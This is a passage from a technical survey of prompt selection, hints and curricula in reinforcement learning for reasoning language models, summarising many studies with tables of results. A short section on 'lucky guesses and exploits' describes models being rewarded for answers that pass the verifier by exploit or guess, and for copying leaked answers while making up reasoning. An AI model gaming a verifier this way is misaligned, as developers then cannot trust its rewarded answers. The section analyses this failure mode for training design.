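Training on one prompt can also change the pass rate on others, whereas the machines in the standard bandit are independent, and playing one doesn't change what the others pay. The change can be a drop, as in the interference that Barakat and colleagues analysed, or a rise. A model that learns a method from one geometry problem may suddenly solve dozens of similar ones, but MoPPS would still base its predictions for those problems on their old failures. GPS can revise its predictions for all of them after a single batch. However, its scores don't account for how much training on one prompt would help with the rest. Two prompts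 that are equally close to a 50% pass rate and add the same variety get the same score, even if one teaches a widely useful method and the other a trick that works only once.

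## What can be done with prompts the model never solves?

Filters and predictors favour prompts that the model already solves some of the time. They leave out the prompts that would extend what it can do, and there may be many of these. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO's training set, and it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

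Some of these prompts are broken, and others only look impossible because the model runs out of tokens before it answers. Qu and colleagues therefore called a problem hard only after 128 failed attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. The true pass rate may still be above zero, since a problem with a pass rate of 0.5% goes unsolved in 128 attempts about half the time. The starting model solved 7.4% of the selected problems at least once in 16 new attempts.

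### More attempts

Sampling more can eventually produce a success, but may take many rollouts. At a pass rate of 1%, more than half of 64-rollout groups contain no success, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires about 300 rollouts. That compute could instead be used for other prompts or more updates.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to split a rollout budget among prompts per batch, rollouts per prompt, and updates. The product of these three numbers is the total number of rollouts. Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an easy set, with starting pass rates of 30% to 60%, and a hard set, where the model had solved each problem at most once in 16 attempts.

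On both sets, the best number of rollouts per prompt rose with the total budget and then levelled off. With 32 prompts per batch, it levelled off at 512 on the easy set. On the hard set it levelled off at a smaller number, and 512 gave worse final results. This seems backwards, since rare successes need more attempts. Cheng and colleagues explain that very large groups use most of their rollouts on prompts the model keeps failing, while smaller groups leave room for more updates on prompts it has started to solve.

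The best group size also depends on the goal. On the hard set, larger groups did more to raise the share of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts, while smaller groups did more to raise the share it solved all four times. When the batch size was fixed, the more updates a run made on the easy set, the better it was to use more rollouts per prompt and fewer prompts. No such rule held on the hard set, where adding prompts partway through training could be better because the model otherwise overfits to the few it has begun to solve.

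Hard prompts also make training less stable. Developers often regularise training by adding the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its next-token choices uncertain, to the objective. Cheng and colleagues got the best results with both terms on the easy set, but on the hard set they destabilised training, and dropping them gave higher rewards. One likely reason is that a group whose answers are all wrong has zero advantages, so only these terms contribute to its update. That can't be the whole explanation, because excluding such groups from the terms reduced the instability but didn't end it.

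Qu and colleagues saw the same thing when they tried to increase exploration on their hard problems. With an entropy bonus, the model's choices became increasingly random, and it solved no more problems than with ordinary training. Looser clipping, which lets rare successes gain probability faster, did no better. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) raises the sampling temperature only for prompts that have stopped giving mixed rewards, and reports better average scores on maths benchmarks. But added randomness is much more likely to make a model fail a problem it has mastered than to make it solve one it has never solved.

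### More weight on rare successes

When the model does solve a hard prompt, the developer can give that success more weight. Gan and colleagues double the advantage of correct answers on hard prompts. The advantages in a group normally sum to zero, so the doubling leaves a net push towards the correct answers.

Besides the gain in accuracy, their average pass@k was at least 5.8 points higher than with the three other methods, on both a 4B and an 8B model. So the extra weight didn't simply make the model repeat one kind of solution. However, they picked each method's best checkpoint by accuracy, which tends to inflate all the scores.

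Plyusov and colleagues start from a different problem. A prompt may have a common solution and a rare one, and a group can be mixed without containing the rare one. If the pass rate is p and the rare solution has probability τ, this happens with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N - (p-\tau)^N - (1-p)^N$$

If a model solves a prompt in p = 50% of rollouts, and τ = 5% of all rollouts reach a rare correct solution, a group can contain both correct and incorrect rollouts, and so produce an update, without including the rare solution. The chance of this is 45% with two rollouts, 66% with eight and 19% with 32. Groups of eight nearly always produce an update but often miss the rare solution, so training can make the common solution more likely and the rare one less likely.

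F-GRPO multiplies all the advantages in a group by $(1-\hat{p})^\gamma$, where $\hat{p}$ is the group's measured pass rate. With γ = 1, a group with one success in eight keeps 87.5% of its update, and a group with seven keeps 12.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B with eight rollouts per prompt, this raised average pass@256 in maths from 64.1% to 70.3%, and adding it to DAPO raised the average from 69.3% to 72.5%. Single-attempt accuracy stayed the same or rose.

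Both methods only rescale successes that the model has already found, so they can't help with a prompt whose rollouts all fail.

### Help in the prompt

A hint can help the model sometimes solve a prompt that it otherwise almost never solves. Suppose a problem needs two ideas, and the model has a 1% chance of finding each. It succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts. If a hint gives away the first idea, the model succeeds once in 100. *QuestA* (2025), which adds part of a worked solution to the question, proves that in a simplified setting, a suitable hint can reduce the number of samples needed to find a solution from about 1/δ to roughly 1/√δ.

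Methods differ in where the hint comes from. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates three levels of hint from a reference solution. The first only names the key idea, the third gives substantial guidance, and none may reveal the answer. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints from the question, a failed attempt and the reference solution, and uses them only when every attempt in a group has failed. The method rejects hints that leak the answer or key calculations, and scores the rest on whether they produce mixed rewards and on how well what the model learns with the hint should transfer to the original prompt.

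Hints also have to disappear, because nobody will supply them when the model is in use. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gives hints only for the steps where the model gets stuck and withdraws them on a fixed schedule. Its 1.5B model performed comparably to 32B models on six maths benchmarks. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a large model from the Chinese company Baidu, sets the probability of a hint at step t to

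$$p_{\text{hint}} = p_{\text{initial}} \cdot e^{-\gamma\, t\, p_x}$$

where $p_x$ is the initial pass rate on the prompt. Easier prompts lose their hints sooner. Read literally, though, a prompt with an initial pass rate of zero keeps its hints at full strength forever, so the hardest prompts would need another rule.

Hints help most when failure is widespread. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) trains models on maths problems with images. Three versions of hinting beat GRPO by 10.4 to 11.4 points on a set chosen for its sparse rewards. In earlier rounds of the project, the share of groups in which every answer was wrong had fallen from 77% to about 30% without hints, which left little for hints to improve.

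The method in *POPE* uses the opening of a human-written solution:

1. Try openings of several lengths, and keep the shortest one that leads the starting model to at least one correct answer.
2. If none does, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Train on every hard problem both with and without its opening, in equal numbers.

Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, with and without easy ones mixed in. They tested every model without hints:

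| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, plus hinted versions | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard, plus hinted versions, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

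The models trained on the problems in the hard set, so only the two competitions test them on new problems. Plain training produced most of the gain on single attempts, which again suggests that many of the "unsolvable" problems had small but nonzero pass rates. Hints did more to raise the number of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. They helped most when easy problems were present, because without hints the easy problems supplied nearly all the reward and the model made little progress on the hard ones.

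Training the model to imitate the full human solutions went badly. Pass@1 was 2.0% on the hard set and fell to 33.9% on AIME.

### What must carry over

Training with a hint raises the pass rate on the hinted prompt, but the goal is to solve the original prompt without the hint. The chance of doing so is roughly the chance of reaching the point where the hint ends, times the chance of finishing from there. Hinted training directly improves only the second chance. Suppose the two chances are 1% and 5%, for a pass rate of 0.05%. If hinted training raises the second to 80%, the pass rate becomes 0.8%, and the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts rises from 0.4% to 6%. Ordinary training can then begin to reinforce the part of the solution that the hint supplied as well.

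Qu and colleagues think reasoning models can do this because they go back over earlier steps. While working from a hint, the model restates it and tries alternatives, so it also practises from points it could have reached alone. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the hint. With that instruction, it did better on the hinted problems and worse on the originals, as their explanation predicts.

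Rewording the task is another way to get a first success. *Prompt-Driven Exploration*, by Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, tests this mainly on robots. One robot policy kept grabbing a nearby mug when instructed to "close the microwave". A second model watched the attempts and suggested wordings such as "push the microwave door until it clicks". The best wording worked just under 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning on attempts made with the new wordings then raised the success rate under the original wording from zero to nearly 100%.

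To help the skill carry over to the original wording, the method mixed in the original prompt and computed updates from the average of an action's log-probabilities under the two wordings. In language-model tasks, it only sped up early learning. On AIME 2026, it reached the same 53.3% as GRPO after three iterations. Rewording helps when a model has the skill but misreads the request, which is probably rarer in competition maths than in kitchen tasks.

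### What an all-wrong group can teach

A developer could also penalise every answer in an all-wrong group instead of ignoring it. The mathematics shows how little this can achieve on its own. Let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the average gradients of log-probability over all right and all wrong answers. For any policy, the average over all its answers is zero:

$$p\,\bar{s}_+ + (1-p)\,\bar{s}_- = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad -\bar{s}_- = p\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

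Penalizing wrong answers pushes the model towards right ones on average, but only in proportion to the pass rate. When the pass rate is low, most of the probability taken from one wrong answer goes to other wrong answers. At a pass rate of 1%, the useful part of the update is a hundredth of the contrast between right and wrong answers, while the noise from individual answers is no smaller, and at zero the update has no useful part.

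Any further information has to come from outside the verifier. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, take it from the model's own uncertainty. In an all-wrong group, each token gets the advantage

$$-\alpha\,(H_{\max} - H)$$

where H is the entropy of the model's choice at that token and $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in the answer. Tokens where the model was confident get the largest penalty. Tokens where it hesitated get almost none, which keeps those alternatives open. In an all-correct group the advantage is αH, so the uncertain tokens get the largest reward.

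Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 2.8 points higher than with GRPO for a 1.7B model and 5.2 points higher for an 8B model. Le and colleagues also tested parts of the method on the smaller model, using three of the benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% |
| Full method | 49.9% |
| All-correct groups only | 47.8% |
| All-wrong groups only | 47.3% |
| Both, with equal advantages for all tokens | 46.9% |

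In the last row, equal penalties and rewards brought almost no gain, which fits the calculation above. All-wrong groups alone added only half a point. The results also depend heavily on α. The full method scored 49.9% with α = 0.1, but 46.8% with 0.05 and 45.8% with 0.3. About 70% of its gain came from AMC23, which has just 40 problems.

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion about entropy. They trained a 7B model repeatedly on the same 1,024 prompts and found that its failed answers showed more uncertainty near the beginning on prompts it later solved. Their method, NAPO, penalises failed answers with high early uncertainty the most, because they expect the model to be easiest to redirect where it is undecided. NAPO raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025, or about three and two problems respectively.

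Their jumps from unsolved to solved may be partly luck. In the better of two continuations, about 120 training prompts went from no successes in 64 attempts to at least one, but 116 went from at least one to none. Le and colleagues spare uncertain tokens from penalties, while Zhu and colleagues penalise uncertain answers. Both report gains, so it isn't yet clear how to interpret entropy in a failed answer.

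*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, combines several remedies in training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The team removed prompts that smaller models consistently solved and sampled more rollouts per prompt, which cut the rate of zero-variance groups by 17%. They then added penalties for length and repetition, which made more of the rewards differ. About 5% of groups still had equal rewards, and the team used Le and colleagues' entropy-based advantages for these. The 5% figure overstates the improvement because it excludes groups whose rewards differ only in these penalties.

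### Lucky guesses and exploits

The less often a model solves a prompt honestly, the larger the share of its rewarded answers that are guesses or exploits. Suppose guesses and exploits pass the verifier in 0.5% of attempts. They make up about 1% of rewarded answers if the model solves the prompt honestly in 50% of attempts, half if it does so in 0.5% of attempts, and all of them if the prompt is impossible.

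The remedies can make the model more likely to be rewarded for a correct answer with unsound reasoning. A group of eight attempts contains such an answer 4% of the time, and a group of 512 contains one 92% of the time. Giving extra weight to rare successes then amplifies the answer's effect on training. Good hints reduce the problem because they raise the rate of sound solutions. A hint that leaks the answer makes it worse, since the model can copy the answer and make up the reasoning.

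### New abilities or sharper old ones

In 2025, Yue and others reported that reinforcement learning raises accuracy on single attempts, but that the starting model solves more problems than the trained one when each gets hundreds of attempts. The starting model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. On this view, training only improves existing abilities. Others have reported that longer training does let models solve new problems.

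Pass@k can't fully settle whether training taught a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, because any finite k turns a question of degree into a yes or no. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1% has a pass@256 of 23%. If training raises the pass rate to 5%, pass@256 is nearly 100%. That is a large practical gain, even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally. Large k also rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

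Yang (2026, *What Outcome RL Buys*) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, all of which could already reason at length. Yang divided each gain in single-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and "reach". Reach is the trained model's success on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same measure with the models swapped. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Reach was at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and maths sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

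This is strong evidence about ordinary training, but weaker evidence about training on hard prompts. If developers filter out the prompts a model never solves, the model is unlikely to learn to solve such problems. Yang did include two models trained with hints, one of them from *QuestA*, and their reach was no more than 1.8 points. Yang also ran a small experiment that gave an 8B model the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved, in five different ways. None led to a clear improvement over plain training when the model was tested on new problems without the help.

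The results in *POPE* are more favourable. On HMMT 2025, which the models were not trained on, training on hard problems raised pass@16 from 53.0% to 63.8% without hints and to 67.5% with hints. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether the starting model would match the trained models if given several hundred.

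## Does training from easy to hard work better than random order?

A model that can't solve a hard problem may be able to work up to it through easier ones. That was the original idea of a curriculum, which requires enough easier problems but no hints. Developers now use "curriculum" for three different procedures, and evidence about one often doesn't apply to the others.

The simplest curriculum is a fixed order, in which the developer ranks all the prompts before training and the model goes through them from easiest to hardest. The ranking can be based on human labels, the number of steps in the solution, or the starting model's pass rates. A staged curriculum divides the prompts into difficulty bands and trains on one band at a time, moving on after a set number of steps or when progress stalls. Continuous re-selection, which the online filters and predictors in earlier sections use, keeps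 choosing prompts that the current model solves about half the time. It has no planned progression, but the chosen problems get harder as the model improves, while the model's pass rate on them stays roughly constant.

All three are alternatives to drawing prompts at random, which under GRPO already produces a curriculum of sorts. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 50% and half a pass rate of 1%, with eight rollouts each. About 93% of the mixed groups, those with both passes and failures, come from the easier half, so the model learns almost entirely from that half at first. If training raises the two pass rates to 95% and 25%, the harder half supplies 73% of the mixed groups. The updates therefore shift from easy to hard prompts even in random order. A deliberate order has to offer some further benefit, such as spending less compute on groups that provide no learning signal.

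### Schedules that fade from easy to hard

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) sort tasks into four levels: trivial, easy, medium and hard. In the puzzle Countdown, the level depends on how many numbers the model has to combine. In Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, the level depends on the length of the plan. For two sets of maths word problems without difficulty labels, they sample 20 answers per question and split the questions into quarters by error rate.

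They give two reasons not to train on one level at a time. A model that has moved on may forget the earlier levels, and a model that spends too long on trivial tasks may pick up shortcuts and very short answers that fail later. Their method, E2H Reasoner, therefore changes the probability of each level gradually. In the version with adjustable settings, the levels have numbers k from 0 to 3, and the probability of drawing level k at step t of T is

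$$S(t,k) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(x_t-k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad x_t = 3\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta}$$

The position $x_t$ moves from the trivial level to the hard one. A larger σ spreads each batch over more levels, and a β below 1 hurries past the easy ones. With both set to 0.5, one of the combinations they illustrate, the shares come out like this:

| Point in training | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard |
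|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| One quarter | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| Halfway | under 0.1% | 6% | 77% | 17% |
| End | 0% | under 0.1% | 12% | 88% |

A second version follows a cosine curve and has no settings. The shares start at 50%, 33%, 17% and 0%, become equal halfway through, and end at 0%, 17%, 33% and 50%.

Parashar and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on five reasoning tasks. They found that E2H models solved problems the untrained models had failed, and kept a higher pass@k even at larger values of k. Easy tasks helped early on, but the schedule had to fade them out to prevent overfitting. These results support the schedule as a whole more clearly than its easy-to-hard order. Over a full run, the setting in the table gives nearly three quarters of the prompts to the two hardest levels, while random draws from equally sized levels would give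 them half. Some of the benefit could come from this difference in mix, which a developer could reproduce in random order.

A similar schedule appears in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a model with 31.6 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3.2 billion for each token. NVIDIA's schedule works on measured pass rates instead of levels:

1. Before reinforcement learning, measure the model's pass rate on every prompt, and drop the prompts it always solves.
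2. In each domain, such as maths or code, choose prompts so that their pass rates follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on a high pass rate.
3. Lower the centre of the curve by the same amount at every step.
4. When progress levels off, measure all the pass rates again with the best checkpoint and build a new schedule.

Each step used 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and the share of each domain stayed fixed. If the curve were centred on 80% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 87 of the 128 prompts would have measured pass rates between 70% and 90%. Later, with the centre at 30%, the same number would lie between 20% and 40%. The measurements go out of date between rounds, so by then the model probably solves these prompts more often than it did when they were measured, and difficulty rises more gently than planned.

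NVIDIA compared this schedule with random sampling, starting from the same intermediate checkpoint and keeping the domain shares identical. It reports that learning was stable across domains with the curriculum, while random sampling biased the model towards easier tasks and kept it from learning the harder ones effectively. It shows learning curves but doesn't quantify the gain. NVIDIA's explanation suggests that the collection contained many easy prompts. If so, random batches stayed mostly easy throughout, while the bell curve gave harder prompts a larger share, and the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the prompts' order from the effect of their proportions.

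### Five procedures on school maths

In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) compared all three kinds of curriculum with ordinary GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The staged curriculum had five overlapping bands, in which the model solved a prompt 5–7, 4–6, 3–5, 2–4 or 1–3 times out of eight. Each stage updated the model only on prompts whose success count at that moment fell within its band.

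Every 50 updates, they tested the model on 128 problems set aside for that band. If two tests in a row failed to beat the best score by more than about one point, they returned to the best checkpoint and moved to the next band. A separate run stayed in the middle band throughout, choosing prompts again as the model changed. The starting model scored 61.4% on the GSM8K test, and these are the scores after training with three random seeds:

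| Procedure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.6% | 64.1% | 64.6% | 64.4% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 65.4% | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.2% |
| Middle band throughout (3–5 correct) | 64.6% | 64.2% | 64.7% | 64.5% |
| Staged, best checkpoint in fourth band (2–4) | 65.6% | 65.4% | 66.8% | 65.9% |
| Staged, 100 updates into fifth band (1–3) | 63.5% | 64.0% | 64.6% | 64.1% |

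The staged curriculum scored higher than the other procedures in every seed by the end of the fourth band, even though the scoring method favoured the others. Li and colleagues report the best test score from any point in the run for the first three procedures, but they chose the staged curriculum's fourth-band checkpoint without looking at test scores.

The differences are small, though. The lead of 1.4 points over the middle band is about 19 of the 1,319 test questions. The plain fixed order achieved more than half of the staged curriculum's gain over ordinary GRPO, and the rest of that gain comes mostly from one seed. The amount of training also differed. Ordinary GRPO made one pass through all 7,473 training problems, while the staged runs drew on 6,833 and reached their fourth-band checkpoints after 700 or 750 updates. The update count leaves out groups that fell outside the current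 band, so it doesn't show how much compute the staged runs used. Li and colleagues therefore describe their study as a comparison of complete procedures.

They conclude that moderately hard prompts help and still harder ones do damage. But their own records suggest that the damage may come partly from training too long on any narrow band. In seeds 1 and 3, when the model stayed in the fourth band for another 100 updates, its accuracy on that band's reserved problems fell by 9 and 12 points, compared with 7 and 5 points for the first 100 updates in the fifth band. Seed 2 was the only one in which the fourth band stayed stable and the fifth did not.

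Li and colleagues also followed 1,495 problems through a run of ordinary GRPO, which helps explain why the fixed order did well. The ranking of the problems by difficulty changed little, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last measurements. But only 21% of the problems that began in the middle band were still there at the end. A fixed order relies only on the ranking, whereas a fixed band relies on pass rates that change during training. For example, at step 5,500 of the fixed order, the next 500 problems had an average starting pass rate of 40%, but the model by then solved 56%.

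### Runs in which the order made no difference

The most direct test of a fixed order is *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026), which used three kinds of generated puzzle whose difficulty could be set exactly. The first is a chain of statements about who has more or fewer of something, in which every step needs the previous answer. In the second, the model adds up a list of quantities. In the third, it works out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. The models trained on lower difficulty levels, and the main test used higher levels they had never seen. For the chains, training used 1 to 5 steps and the test used 6 to 18.

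Uniform random sampling competed with four schedules. Two used one level at a time, either rising or falling. The other two began with only the easiest or only the hardest level and added the rest gradually. Mordig and colleagues gave every schedule the same number of updates and tried six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. None of the schedules consistently beat random sampling. On the hardest unseen levels of the two arithmetic tasks, GRPO gave these results for random sampling and for the schedule that rises one level at a time:

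| Task and model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 11 or more steps, Llama 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Chains of 11 or more steps, Llama 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Chains of 11 or more steps, Qwen 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Chains of 11 or more steps, Qwen 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Sums of 16 or more quantities, Llama 1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Sums of 16 or more quantities, Llama 3B | 10% | 87% | 85% |
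| Sums of 16 or more quantities, Qwen 0.6B | 51% | 59% | 58% |

Training itself made a large difference in several rows, so a benefit from a better order could have shown up on these tasks. Answer length also hardly depended on the schedule.

The training runs were short, drawing about 49,000 prompts for the chains, 41,000 for the sums and 10,000 for the truth-teller puzzles. If each batch held 256 prompts, the runs had roughly 190, 160 and 40 updates. The puzzle result is therefore weaker evidence than the others, because 40 updates give any schedule little time to have an effect. Mordig and colleagues also point out that they tested only schedules set in advance and measured final accuracy rather than the speed of learning.

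The study's starting models could already solve some of the training tasks at every difficulty level. Even Llama 1B, the weakest on these tasks, solved 39% of the five-step chains and 4% of the sums of ten quantities. At a pass rate of 4%, a group of eight answers includes both correct and incorrect ones 28% of the time, so random sampling would still supply a learning signal from the hardest training level. The study is good evidence that order matters little under these conditions, but it doesn't test a model that fails the harder levels completely.

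*NebulaExp-8B* (2026), from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, reports a comparison on mixed practical data. ZTE's team took an 8-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on worked answers, and trained it with GRPO on 10,000 prompts in maths, code and instruction following. Each run made four passes through the data with five rollouts per prompt, or about 200,000 rollouts in all. The curriculum run practised on easy prompts first and then on hard ones:

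| Training prompts | Average of 11 benchmarks | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only (pass rate above 0 but below 50%) | 60.74 | 42.50 | 33.75 | 25.45 |
| Easy, then hard | 60.41 | 46.67 | 28.33 | 24.25 |
| All except 0% and 100% | 60.24 | 41.88 | 26.84 | 23.95 |
| All | 59.89 | 40.83 | 31.87 | 23.65 |
| Easy only (50% or more, but below 100%) | 59.44 | 40.21 | 29.33 | 19.16 |

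ZTE's team concludes that hard prompts alone work better than a curriculum, and suggests that a model this small may gain more from concentrated practice. The gap between the top two rows is a third of a point. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so reliably solving one more would raise the average by 0.3. The curriculum is 4 points ahead on one AIME test and 5 points behind on the other. The gap between hard-only and easy-only training is larger, at 1.3 points, but coding alone accounts for about 44% of it.

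The coding result is puzzling because the team's rule, read literally, puts no code in the hard set. They measured pass rates on code with only two rollouts, which can give only 0%, 50% or 100%. Either they sorted code differently, or the runs differed in subject as well as difficulty. The model they later trained with their chosen recipe started from an average of 60.99, higher than any row in the table. If these five runs started from the same model, none of them improved its average, and ranking them by that average is weak evidence about how to train well.

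The team found a similar ranking when they fine-tuned a model on worked maths solutions, without rewards. Training on 75,000 long solutions alone gave an average of 46.6, compared with 45.0 for training on 75,000 short solutions and then the long ones, and 44.6 for mixing the short and long solutions. In both experiments, the choice of examples changed the average more than their order did.

### How much one level teaches another

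Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer a reason why the best order could depend on the task. Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, so they bear only indirectly on reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for four passes through 800 to 1,000 examples of Sudoku, code or iGSM (synthetic maths problems). One schedule went from easy to hard, another sampled at random, and the third followed the easy-to-hard order but replaced half of each stage with random examples:

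| Task | Easy to hard | Half ordered, half random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| iGSM | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Code | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

A different schedule did best on each of the three tests. The Sudoku test had 1,000 puzzles, so a difference of 4 points there is probably real. The other two tests had only 200 problems, and random sampling led on code by five problems.

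The proposed explanation concerns what happens to the easy levels once training has moved on. Let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the gradients of the loss on levels i and j. A small update on level j lowers the loss on level i in proportion to the overlap of the two gradients, $g_i \cdot g_j$. Ding and Ye divide this by the effect of training on level i directly:

$$\text{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{g_i \cdot g_i}$$

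A value of 0.8 means that practising level j helps level i 80% as much as practising level i itself. A negative value means that practising level j makes the model worse at level i. In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles kept improving the model on easier ones, so it could safely stop practising those. In iGSM and code, training on harder levels helped easier ones much less, and the model got worse at the earlier levels when it trained in strict order.

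Ding and Ye then built a schedule that measures these overlaps every 25 steps and returns to whichever levels are getting too little help. It scored 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%, the best result on every task. Checking the gradients is more informative than assuming that mastered levels stay mastered. But they report results for several values of the schedule's thresholds on the same three benchmarks, so its lead of about one point on code could easily come from tuning or chance.

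In another experiment, closer to reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on its own answers. Easy-to-hard order beat random sampling by about one point on both GSM8K and code. Random sampling had done better on code in the earlier experiment, but neither difference on code is large enough to show which order is better for it.

### When working up to a task saves effort

A simplified example shows how training on easier tasks first can reduce the number of attempts needed for a success. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right half the time. It then needs 1,024 attempts on average to succeed once. Suppose instead that it trains on two-step tasks first, then on four-step tasks, and so on up to ten. If mastering one length makes all its steps reliable, only two steps are uncertain at each stage. One success then takes four attempts on average at each stage,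 or 20 over the five stages.

If practice on short tasks doesn't carry over, the last stage alone still takes 1,024 attempts, and the earlier stages add more. Training in stages therefore saves attempts only if the total across all stages is lower than for training directly on the hard task. Parashar and colleagues prove a similar result for a more general model of learning, in which a well-chosen sequence of stages needs fewer samples than training directly on the final task.

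Random order is a much stronger baseline than direct training. If the model draws the five lengths at random, a fifth of its attempts go to whichever length it is ready to learn. It then needs at most about 100 attempts where perfect staging needs 20, or five times as many, while direct training in this example needs about 50 times as many. A proof that a curriculum beats direct training therefore doesn't show that it beats a random mix.

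### A proof for adaptive selection

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, analyse an autocurriculum, in which the model's own successes and failures decide what it practises. Their result for learning from a verifier depends on three quantities:

- ε is the share of prompts that the finished system may get wrong.
- d measures how varied the possible models are, and so roughly how many examples it takes to single out a good one. For a finite set of models, it is at most the base-2 logarithm of their number.
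- C measures how poorly the starting model covers correct solutions. On every prompt, the starting model must produce the right chain of reasoning with a probability of at least 1/C.

Without a curriculum, the learner needs about d/ε prompts, and has to sample about C rollouts on each to find a correct one. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the total number of rollouts is

$$\frac{C\,d}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{without a curriculum, and} \quad C\,d + \frac{d}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{with one.}$$

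The saving comes from boosting, a classical technique that builds an accurate predictor out of several mediocre ones:

1. Sample many rollouts from the starting model on a small set of prompts, and train a first model on the correct ones.
2. Run the models trained so far on fresh prompts, and pick out mainly those they get wrong.
3. Sample from the starting model again on these prompts, and train another model on the correct rollouts.
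4. Repeat, and combine the answers of all the models.

Each model has to be right on only about three quarters of the prompts it is trained for, which takes around d prompts instead of d/ε. The learner therefore needs the large number of rollouts per prompt, C, on far fewer prompts. Finding the remaining failures accounts for the d/ε term, but it takes little compute per prompt because the trained models do the checking.

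Take C = 1,000, d = 100 and a target error of 1%. Without a curriculum, the formula gives 1,000 × 100 / 0.01, or 10 million rollouts. With one, it gives 100,000 + 10,000, or 110,000, which is 91 times fewer. In general, the ratio of the two costs is

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon + 1/C}$$

so the saving can never exceed C or 1/ε. If the starting model already produces the right reasoning half the time (C = 2), the same calculation gives 20,000 rollouts against 10,200, and the curriculum only halves the cost. By this formula, adaptive selection pays off most when the starting model rarely succeeds and the developer wants very few errors.

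These formulas leave out substantial logarithmic factors. For a target error of 1%, the method needs 16 × ln(100), or about 74, rounds of training, multiplied by a large unspecified constant. That could cancel the entire 91-fold saving. The theorem describes how the training required grows as the target error shrinks, but not how much a particular run will need.

Rajaraman and colleagues also make assumptions that differ from ordinary practice. The candidate models always give the same answer to the same prompt, each prompt has exactly one right answer, the verifier never errs, and at least one candidate solves every prompt. The final system combines many models, whereas GRPO continuously updates a single model. However, the analysis needs no assumption about how difficult the prompts are or how difficulty varies among them.

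The proof doesn't support an easy-to-hard order. The method looks for prompts that its current models get wrong, and it always samples new solutions from the original starting model. Learning an easy problem therefore never makes a hard one easier to solve, whereas it did in the ten-step example. Rajaraman and colleagues describe DAPO's filter as a rough practical version of their idea. The resemblance is only partial, because DAPO discards prompts on which every rollout fails, and their method would concentrate on many of those. They leave the case where learning easier problems helps the model solve harder ones to a second paper.

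### Why the studies disagree

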